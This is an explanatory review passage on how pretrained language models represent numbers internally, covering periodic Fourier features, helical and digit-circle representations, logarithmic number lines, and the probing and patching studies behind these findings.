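# Fourier features and helical number representations in pretrained language models

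## What is a periodic representation of a number?

A language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, has no separate number type. It handles 37 much as it handles the word "apple", as a vector, which is a list of values adjusted by training. A periodic representation is a pattern in those values that repeats at a fixed step as the number grows. With a step of 10, the vectors for 7, 17, 27 and 37 share some component, which has a different value for 8, 18 and 28. The whole numbers can be pictured as winding around a dial with ten marks.

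Researchers have found such patterns, mostly repeating every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, in many models pretrained on large amounts of general text. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) linked them to how models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed that the circles combine with a straight line to form a helix. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

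### From text to scores

A model receives text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Frequent strings, including many numbers, end up as single tokens. This can treat similar numbers inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out that under GPT-3's scheme 710 might get its own token while 711 did not. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cuts longer numbers into three-digit chunks from the left. Llama 3 also has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) explains that using single tokens for multi-digit numbers shortens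 sequences and reduces the computation needed to run the model, but requires a large vocabulary of numbers. Other model families, including PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen, split every number into digits.

Baeumel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modular Arithmetic* that a model with multi-digit tokens must produce a short sum's whole answer in one pass, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can produce the next digit and leave the rest for later passes. Whole-number tokens also give researchers one vector per number to study. For this reason, Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers that are single tokens, which are 0 to 361 in GPT-J, 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 in Llama-3.1-8B.

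Nothing about the token for 37 marks it as one more than 36. The model looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and any relation between the two numbers has to come from training. The embedding then enters the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, layer $l$ updates the stream $h$ by

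$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ comes from attention and $m^l$ from the MLP, or feed-forward layer. Attention carries information between positions. In the prompt "15 + 93 =", it is the only route by which anything about 15 can reach the equals sign, where the model must produce its answer. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction back to the stream in proportion to the outcome.

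After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so one can split a logit into contributions from individual layers, a decomposition set out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). (A normalization step complicates this slightly; it rescales the contributions.)

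### Finding a period

A periodic feature of a number $n$ repeats each time $n$ increases by the period $T$. Its frequency is $1/T$ cycles per unit. The residue of $n$ mod $T$ is the remainder after dividing $n$ by $T$, so 37 has residue 7 mod 10 and 2 mod 5. A circle of period $T$ places $n$ at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, so numbers with the same residue share a point. The point's coordinates are $\cos(2\pi n/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi n/T)$. A Fourier feature is a direction, or a pair of directions, in the model's activations along which the value varies with $n$ in this way.

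No single entry of an embedding need follow a clean wave, so researchers search all of them together. They line up the embeddings in numerical order and apply the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a sequence contains. The version that Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use comes to this when written out in cosines and sines:

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \frac{x_n}{\sqrt N}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{N} - i\,\sin\frac{2\pi k n}{N}\right).$$

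Here $x_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$, and $N$ is the number of embeddings, which is 1,000 for Llama 3. The integer $k$ runs from 0 to $N-1$ and sets the frequency being tested, $k/N$. The symbol $i$ is the square root of −1, which keeps the cosine and sine parts separate. The transform runs across the number tokens, separately for each entry of the vector. Summing the squared magnitudes over all entries gives the power $\lVert F_k\rVert^2$, and a peak in power at the frequency $1/T$ indicates a period of $T$.

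To see why the formula works, suppose one entry of the embedding equals $\cos(2\pi n/10)$. At a frequency of 1/10, the cosine in the formula rises and falls in step with the entry, so the terms add up, and with $N = 1000$ the power is $N/4 = 250$. An equal peak appears at the mirror frequency 9/10. At every other frequency, the terms cancel and the power is zero.

Real features need not be pure waves. A pattern that depends only on the last digit can have power at frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and so on. Since 2/10 corresponds to a period of 5 and 5/10 to a period of 2, one irregular ten-step pattern can produce several peaks. The choice of $N$ also matters because a period that does not divide $N$ falls between the measured frequencies, and its power spreads across them. Kantamneni and Tegmark left 361 out of their GPT-J analysis because 360 has more divisors. Low frequencies are the hardest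 to interpret because an entry that rises in a straight line with $n$ also produces strong power there, so it is hard to tell a circle with a long period from a line using the spectrum alone.

### The number 37 on four circles

The periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 recur throughout the literature. On circles of radius 1 they place 37 as follows.

| Period | Residue of 37 | Angle | Coordinates (cos, sin) | Angle between neighbouring numbers | Numbers from 0 to 99 at the same point |
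|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 180° | 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 72° | 20 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 36° | 10 |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | (−0.68, 0.73) | 3.6° | 1 |

For $T = 2$, the sine is zero for every whole number, so the numbers lie on a line segment rather than around a circle, with even numbers at one end and odd numbers at the other.

The two fastest circles together determine the last digit, because each of the ten digits has its own pair of residues mod 2 and mod 5. For example, an odd number with residue 2 mod 5 must end in 7, since numbers with residue 2 mod 5 end in 2 or 7 and only 7 is odd. This is a case of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the residues modulo two numbers with no common factor determine the residue modulo their product. The correspondence also holds for sums. Fu and colleagues point out that addition mod 10 splits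 into two smaller, independent problems, addition mod 2 and addition mod 5.

None of this distinguishes 37 from 47 or 87. Telling them apart requires a rough measure of size, which a circle with a long period or a straight line can provide.

Using several circles makes the representation more robust to noise, even though the circle for $T = 100$ alone identifies every number from 0 to 99 and the circle for $T = 10$ already contains the last digit. At $T = 100$, neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of more than 1.8 degrees turns 37 into 36 or 38. The margin for error is 18 degrees at $T = 10$, 36 at $T = 5$ and 90 at $T = 2$. Once the circles with shorter periods have fixed the last digit as 7, the $T = 100$ circle only has to separate 37 from 27 and 47, which lie 36 degrees away on either side, so its margin grows from 1.8 degrees to 18.

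Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about a model's output scores for 15 + 93, in a study covering a range of 520 numbers. To pick out 108 on its own, a wave with a period of 520 would have to peak at exactly the right place, which is hard for a model to learn. If faster waves separate 108 from the numbers around it, the slow wave only has to peak near 108.

The margins above assume circles of equal size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, the fitted circles are larger for longer periods, which restores some of the spacing lost at those periods. The argument from noise explains why several circles would be useful, but not how training produces them.

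### From circle to helix

If we add a third coordinate to the circle for $T = 10$, perpendicular to its plane and proportional to $n$, the point traces a helix as $n$ increases. The numbers 7, 17, 27 and 37, which coincide on the circle, now lie directly above one another, each a full turn apart. A point's height along the axis gives the number's size, and its angle around the axis gives the last digit.

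A line also separates numbers that a circle with a long period places too close together. At $T = 100$, 99 and 0 are only 3.6 degrees apart because the circle closes on itself, but they are at opposite ends of a line.

Several circles can be combined with one line, a structure Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. Their version uses the four periods in the table and has nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle. Nine dimensions are too many to draw at once, but each circle can be drawn with the line as a separate helix (for $T = 2$, a zigzag).

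### What the methods can show

A Fourier spectrum describes a set of vectors but doesn't show how the model uses them, so researchers combine it with four other methods.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as $n$ mod 10, from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the classifier form in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. High accuracy on numbers absent from the probe's training data shows that the property is linearly decodable. The test needs new numbers because embeddings often have more dimensions than the vocabulary has numbers, in which case a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training numbers, including a random one. Fu and colleagues therefore score their probes on held-out numbers. High held-out accuracy still does not show that any later layer uses the property.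 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use.

A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may still be present. On a circle of period 10, even and odd numbers alternate around the rim, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe for parity therefore fails on those two coordinates, although the position determines parity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a case from grammar in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones did.

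With the logit lens, researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if computation stopped there. The resulting scores show which answers rank highest at each depth. Researchers can also apply the matrix to the output of a single layer, which can show, for instance, that the layer raises the score of every even number. The method assumes that intermediate vectors have the same format as final ones, which may be false in early layers. It is also correlational, because it doesn't test whether the model uses the information recovered from the stream.

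Activation patching tests whether a model relies on a representation by intervening on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark run a model on a clean prompt $a + b$ and store the residual stream at the token for $a$. They then run a corrupted prompt $a' + b$, replace the vector for $a'$ with the stored one, and measure how much the logit of the original answer rises, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. A rise shows that the vector contains information the output depends on, but not which part of the vector matters, so they also patch in a reconstruction built only from the fitted line and circles. If the logit still rises, the fit has kept information the model uses. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in shuffled order, has no such effect. The result depends on the layer and position chosen, and it reveals little about what later layers do with the inserted vector.

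In ablation, researchers instead remove a component or a direction, by setting it to zero or to its average, and see what the model loses. Zhou and colleagues remove chosen frequencies by replacing a vector with the nearest one that contains none of them. A drop in accuracy is evidence that the removed part mattered, though an imprecise ablation can also damage other information. If accuracy doesn't change, the removed part may still have mattered, because a second copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn. This is likely with number circles, since a model that lost its circle for $T = 10$ could still recover the last digit from the circles for $T = 2$ and $T = 5$.

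These limits make it necessary to distinguish three claims: that a periodic pattern is present, that the model uses it, and that a particular algorithm operates on it.

Spectra and linear probes both provide evidence about whether a model represents numbers periodically, but they can disagree. Fu and colleagues proved that no linear probe can classify $n$ mod $T$ above chance without power at period $T$ or its harmonics. They also proved that this power can be arbitrarily large while every such probe stays close to chance, because differences among numbers with the same residue can be much larger than the differences between residues. A spectral peak is therefore a weaker finding than a successful probe.

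Showing that a model uses a periodic representation requires patching or ablation, and the result applies only to the task tested. For example, a model may use a circular representation of numbers when it adds but not when it copies a date.

The claim about an algorithm needs the most evidence. Suppose a researcher takes the problem 37 + 25 and moves the first number's position on every circle, and on the line, to that of 38, and the model's answer changes from 62 to 63. This would happen if the network rotates one number's position by the angle of the other, but also if it looks up the sum in a stored table indexed by residue and approximate size. To distinguish these mechanisms, researchers have to find the intermediate quantities that the layers compute between the operands and the answer, and check that changing those quantities alters the answer as it would under the proposed algorithm.

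## What shows that language models place numbers on circles?

The embedding table is the simplest place to look for circles, because no layer has yet acted on the numbers there. Zhou and colleagues applied a Fourier transform across the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520, in order, in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The model they plotted had been fine-tuned on addition, which could have added the pattern, but they found similar peaks in other pretrained models. A copy trained on addition from random initial weights, without pretraining on text, had no such peaks, so the method doesn't create them by itself.

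A period of 2.5 corresponds to a frequency of 4/10, so each step of 1 moves the point 144 degrees around the circle. The numbers 0 to 4 land on the same five points as on the circle for $T = 5$, but in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. This circle therefore also encodes the residue mod 5, with consecutive numbers 144 degrees apart instead of 72.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted GPT-2's number embeddings in two dimensions, and the numbers grouped by size and by whether they were multiples of 10. Both observations describe the set of vectors as a whole, and a spectral peak can be misleading, so probes that decode individual numbers provide stronger evidence.

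### Reading one digit at a time

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) began by testing Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. A model that stored the total as a slightly noisy quantity should instead make small errors, answering 831 or 834 more often than 823 or 633 when the correct total is 833.

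They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose wrongly for 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. On a noisy number line, the pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest because they are furthest apart.

Levy and Geva looked for digits inside the model by training a separate probe for each digit position. Each probe is a matrix with two rows, so it maps an activation to a point in the plane. Training brings that point as close as possible to the digit's position on a circle whose period is the base, $b$. The predicted digit is the point's angle divided by $360°/b$ and rounded, and the predicted digits together give the number. For example, the target for the tens digit of 375 is (−0.31, −0.95), at an angle of 252 degrees.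 If the probe outputs (−0.25, −0.90), the angle is about 254 degrees, and 254/36 rounds to 7.

Levy and Geva fed the numbers up to 2,000 into Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. Averaged over layers 3 and above, the base-10 probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, they made no mistakes on the test numbers. Most other bases from 2 to 14 reached no more than about 20%. Base 10's higher accuracy isn't due to having fewer digits to recover, since numbers up to 2,000 have up to four digits in base 10 but at most three in bases 13 and 14. Base 5 did better than the other alternatives but was still well below base 10, perhaps because its last digit is the residue mod 5, which has its own circle. A single circle for the whole number (base 2000) gave the right answer less than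 1% of the time.

Mistral splits numbers into single digits, so one would expect it to represent them digit by digit. Llama 3's whole-number tokens carry no information about spelling, which makes its preference for base 10 more surprising. The probes also worked to some extent on number words that were not in their training data. At layer 14 of Llama, they correctly decoded 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

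These digit circles are similar to the circles in a spectrum, but not identical. The units digit repeats every 10 numbers, so its circle has $T = 10$. The tens digit repeats every 100 numbers, but its target stays still for ten numbers and then jumps 36 degrees. A smooth circle with $T = 100$ moves 3.6 degrees at every step instead. A probe could also read the tens digit from a smooth circle, though with little room for error near a jump, such as between 39 and 40. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model has a circle for each digit or smooth circles for the number as a whole.

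Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the signs of the two coordinates that the probe for one digit reads. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to it, mod 10, so an edit to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of its answers were at least close to the target, for instance with the edited digit off by one. Moving the activation along a linear probe's direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time, and replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time.

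The circles thus have some influence on the output, but the edit usually failed. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the same number, or that some information has moved to later positions before layer 3. They also multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number. An edit that strong probably produces vectors unlike those that occur in normal use.

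### Reading the whole number from waves

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, decoded each number in one step from its embedding alone. They studied Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, all of which have a token for every integer from 0 to 999.

The difficulty is that a model has only one embedding for 42. An ordinary classifier learns a separate category for each number, so if 42 is missing from its training data, it has no way to give 42 as an answer. Their probe avoids this by using a fixed table of sine and cosine values. For an embedding $\mathbf{x}$, it gives each candidate number $n$ the score

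$$\mathrm{score}_n(\mathbf{x}) = (W_{\text{out}}\,\mathbf{s}_n)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{s}_n$ lists the values of the waves at $n$. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 dimensions, $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the wave values into the same space, and training sets both. The number with the highest score is the probe's answer. Since the waves have a value at every $n$, the probe can recognise 42 without having seen its embedding.

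Kadlčík and colleagues compared this probe with a linear probe, one that predicts the logarithm of the number, and one of the same design that uses binary digits instead of waves. They repeated the training 20 times, each time holding out a different twentieth of the numbers for testing. The sinusoidal probe did best throughout and was nearly perfect on most models. Its accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order, so the flexibility of a large fit doesn't explain its success.

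The comparison with binary digits is the most informative, because the two probes differ only in the table of values. The linear probe is judged more strictly, since its single output must be within half a unit of the right number on a scale of 1,000. It can therefore score badly even when it puts the numbers in roughly the right order.

One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. Its embeddings show little of the wave structure, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. It still made mistakes on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require clean circles in the embedding table, although later layers might build circles that the embeddings lack.

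Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether models make mistakes on the numbers that the probe misreads. In the OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, 21% to 41% of addition errors involved one of these numbers. These shares are hard to interpret because they tend to be higher where the probe misreads more numbers, and having more misread numbers means that more errors will involve one by chance.

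The comparison is clearer in Llama 3 1B, because the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. These numbers appeared in fewer than 1% of the addition problems but in 4.6% of the addition errors. In subtraction, they appeared in about 0.6% of the problems and only 0.4% of the errors.

Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers until the probe decoded them correctly, without changing the rest of the model. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving any of the four numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is causal evidence that the wave pattern matters, but it comes from only four tokens in one small model, and they call its scale anecdotal.

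### The same pattern across models and layers

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, measured how closely the patterns match between models. Embeddings from different models have different axes and often different lengths, so the researchers couldn't compare them entry by entry. Instead, they measured how similar each pair of numbers is within one model, then checked whether the same pairs are similar in another. Across eight models, the agreement was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces that all the vocabularies share, though the Phi models matched the others less well.

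They also ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength and found that the top 63 were the same in every model. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff at which agreement was perfect, which makes the result look stronger. Even so, the rankings for the random word pieces did not agree to that extent.

To look beyond the embeddings, Štefánik and colleagues built a stricter probe. The earlier probe could mix its waves freely, so the result didn't have to be a clean wave. In the new one, each feature corresponds to a single wave, and training sets the wave's frequency, height and starting point. They tested both probes on activations from every layer of six models reading recipes, medical codes, legal documents and mathematical problems. On numbers absent from training, both exceeded 80% accuracy in nearly all cases and 90% in most. The weak results came mainly from the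 first and last layers, where information about the number is spread over many more features.

Earlier probing studies mostly used bare numbers or templated arithmetic questions. Štefánik and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on such templates did poorly on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. So a probe's accuracy on "375 + 0 =" does not reliably predict how well it would decode 375 in a recipe.

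A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on most of the others. Probes trained on all layers but one came close to 100% accuracy on the held-out layer, for the intermediate layers of all six models. The researchers attribute this consistency mainly to the fact that a circle in the residual stream stays there unless a layer overwrites it. In Llama 3.2 1B, the attention output largely lacked the wave pattern, and the MLP then restored much of it.

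An intervention gives some evidence that models also use this format. When models got a multiplication or division problem wrong, Štefánik and colleagues shifted the activation towards a vector that their probe decodes as the correct answer. At the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The inserted vector already contained the answer, so the experiment shows that later layers can turn a number in this format into output, but not how the model would have computed that number.

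The follow-up excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so it did not test whether OLMo 2 32B, the exception in the earlier study, forms circles after its embedding layer.

### Numbers on a line

Other researchers have described the same kind of activations without referring to circles. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, asked Llama 2 and Mistral models to add numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to recover the numbers from the residual stream. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer. A small neural network did no better as a probe, which the researchers took as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly linear.

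The word "linearly" in their title refers to the probe, which predicts $\log_2 x$ as a linear function of the activations. Equal steps along the probe's direction therefore correspond to equal ratios between numbers, such as from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 200. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same target for its probes.

The readings were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half came within 1% of the true number. For 5,678, a 1% margin is about 57 in either direction, which leaves the last two digits undetermined.

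Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations along the direction during four-digit additions. In layers 14 to 19, the model then gave a larger answer 73% of the time, far more often than when they scaled up the existing activation. This shows that the direction affects the answer's size, but the test is looser than Levy and Geva's, which required a specific number.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model uses individual digits. For the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the token "6" with the corresponding activation from a run in which the first number was 9999. A probe at that token reads the value of the number so far, which the replacement changes from 56 to 99. If the model used that value, the answer should have become 11,212, the sum of 9978 and 1234. The model output 7,212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the replacement had changed only the 6 to a 9.

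### Numbers on a compressed scale

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) studied the spacing directly. They took numbers from groups around successive powers of ten and reduced their activations to one dimension with two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) uses those values to find a direction along which the activations vary with them.

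They then measured how the gap between neighbouring groups changes from one power of ten to the next. A ratio of 10 means the spacing follows the numbers' actual values, a ratio of 1 means it is logarithmic, and a ratio below 1 means large numbers are squeezed together even more than on a logarithmic scale. As a control, they ran the same analysis on strings of random letters of the same lengths as the numbers.

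| Model | Numbers in order (PCA) | Letter strings in order (PCA) | Gap ratio for numbers (PCA) | Gap ratio for numbers (PLS) | Variance along the PCA line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 60% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 48% |
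| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 35% |

The two "in order" columns give a rank correlation, which is 1 when the projection preserves the order perfectly. Under PCA, the spacing in most models is close to logarithmic or even more compressed. PLS gives less compression in every model, which AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute to PLS using the true values to choose the direction. Llama-3.1-8B barely keeps the numbers in order under PCA, so its PCA gap ratio means little.

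In Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings line up by length almost as well as the numbers do, which suggests that part of the apparent number line reflects how many tokens a number takes up. But the line accounted for roughly twice as much of the variance for numbers as for letters in these two models, so length is unlikely to explain everything.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between whole activation vectors for numbers from 1 to 1,000. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms at the best layers, against 0.51 to 0.69 with differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithm explained 55 to 63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15%.

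Cacioli reports no sign of a leftover periodic pattern, but the study planned to test specifically for one only if the other models fitted poorly, and never ran that test. The choice of numbers would also have made such a pattern hard to detect. Of the 26 numbers, 17 are 10 or larger, and all of these except 15 end in 0. Numbers ending in 0 share a single point on the circles for $T = 2$, 5 and 10, so these circles could contribute almost nothing to the distances between those numbers.

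### Whether these descriptions conflict

A line and a set of circles can occupy different directions of the same activations, as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. Each method detects a different part of this structure. PCA finds the direction with the most variation, which likely represents size, and in the models above that direction left between 40% and 69% of the variance unexplained. A linear probe for size ignores the circles and recovers an approximate value, while circular probes recover the digits that this value doesn't determine.

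Some arrangements of numbers also resemble both a line and a circle. When Levy and Geva plotted the number representations in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B along their two main directions, the numbers formed two half-circles, one for 0 to 99 and one for the rest, each in numerical order. The ends of a half-circle don't meet, so it preserves order as a line does. When Levy and Geva averaged the representations of all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages at layer 5 formed a circular pattern.

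The stronger claims do conflict. Kadlčík and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that models encode numbers linearly. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a line alone is too imprecise to recover exact numbers, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' accuracy figures. Cacioli, by contrast, finds that digit structure is secondary in how much of the distance between vectors it explains, but a small component can still determine the last digit of an answer.

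A component's size also does not show how much the model uses it. Cacioli shifted activations along the direction for magnitude while Llama compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, the shift changed the probability of the model's choice by 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than a random direction's. Cacioli acknowledges that a single direction may miss other ways late layers use magnitude.

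It remains unclear whether the size component is closer to linear or logarithmic. The answer depends partly on which numbers a study includes, because the two are nearly indistinguishable over a narrow range, such as 500 to 560, but differ greatly between 1 and 1,000. None of these studies tested whether circles plus a logarithmic coordinate fit the activations better than circles plus a linear one.

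## Where do the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from?

These periods reflect the decimal system, but a model could learn that system from text in several ways. People write some numbers more often than others, certain numbers tend to appear near certain words, and some texts contain sums. Fu and colleagues ran experiments to separate these influences.

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in the spectra of transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and of language models with other designs, such as Mamba. They also appear in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that tend to occur near it.

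### Peaks in the counts themselves

Fu and colleagues found peaks at the same periods without using a model. They counted how often each number token occurs in a training text and applied the Fourier transform to the list of counts.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 probably come from people's preference for round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. Small numbers were more frequent than large ones, and round numbers were more frequent than other numbers of similar size. *On Round Numbers* (2010), an analysis of Dutch, English, German and French texts, relates roundness to the arithmetical properties of "10-ness", "2-ness" and "5-ness".

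An invented case shows how this habit produces several peaks. Suppose that each number from 0 to 999 occurs four times if it ends in 0, twice if it ends in 5, and once otherwise. The Fourier spectrum of these counts has a power of 160 at periods 5 and 2.5, a power of 40 at periods 10, 3.33 and 2, and none at any other period. This resembles the spectrum of a model's embeddings. But 3 and 8 have the same count, so the counts don't show which of them is even.

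### Why power does not guarantee separable residues

To read $n$ mod $T$ from an embedding, a linear probe has to separate $T$ classes of numbers, one for each residue. Whether it can do so depends on how far apart the classes are compared with how spread out each one is. Fu and colleagues measure these quantities with two matrices, the between-class scatter $S_B$ and the within-class scatter $S_W$:

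$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} u_r u_r^\top, \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w_n w_n^\top.$$

Here $u_r$ is the average embedding of the numbers with residue $r$, minus the average of all the embeddings, and $w_n$ is the embedding of $n$, minus the average for its residue. $S_B$ measures the spread of the averages of the residue classes, and $S_W$ measures the spread of numbers within their classes. The trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total spread over all directions.

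The Fourier spectrum determines both totals. If $\Phi_T$ is the combined power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \ldots, (T-1)/T$, then

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N},$$

and the power at all other frequencies except zero, divided by $N$, gives $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$. This is because averaging over numbers with the same residue preserves any wave that repeats every $T$ numbers and cancels the rest.

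If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the class averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can do better than chance. Their proof covers only probes that rely on differences between averages. Logistic regression, the probe they use, is one of these, because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when the averages are equal. Other linear classifiers can still beat chance. For example, give the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 the values −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both classes average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a classifier that labels every positive value even is right for six of the eight numbers.

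The theorem's other half states that $\Phi_T$ can be as large as one likes while linear probes stay near chance. To prove it, Fu and colleagues write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the residue and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below $n$. With $T = 5$, for instance, 7 has $r = 2$ and $m = 1$. They then give each number a one-dimensional embedding

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

$A$ sets the distance between residues, and $B$ sets the distance between successive numbers with the same residue. The following table uses the numbers 0 to 24, with $T = 5$ and $A = 1$.

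| | $B = 0.1$ | $B = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 7 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Value of 12 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Value of 8 | 3.1 | 13 |
| Between-class scatter | 2 | 2 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.02 | 200 |
| Power $\Phi_5$ | 50 | 50 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | at most 36% |

When $B = 0.1$, 7 and 12 are close together and the five classes form separate clusters. When $B = 10$, 7 lies next to 8, and the residues along the line repeat 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most five stretches and give each stretch one label. Any stretch that covers several of these cycles contains the five residues about equally often, so about a fifth of its numbers match the label. With 25 numbers, the classifier can gain a little accuracy at the ends of the stretches, but with 1,000 numbers its accuracy cannot exceed 20.4%.

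Setting $B = 5$ gives $e(n) = n$, the ordinary number line. Its $\Phi_5$ is also 50, and no linear classifier can sort numbers on a line by their residue mod 5 much better than chance.

The theorem, however, concerns the amount of power, not whether it forms a visible peak. In the example with $B = 10$, the values rise so steeply with $n$ that the frequencies next to 1/5 have more power than 1/5 itself, so a plot would show a dip there. We would need to study trained models to find out whether a clear peak can also mislead.

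Real embeddings have many dimensions, which allows a probe to choose a direction in which the classes are far apart and individually compact. The best ratio it can find along any direction $v$ lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B v}{v^\top S_W v} \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}.$$

The within-class scatter is $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)$ along its widest direction and $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ along its narrowest. If these values differ greatly, the bounds can too, and the classes may be well separated or overlap almost completely. The power spectrum does not show which is the case, because it sums power over all embedding dimensions and discards information about direction.

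### The same peaks in two networks

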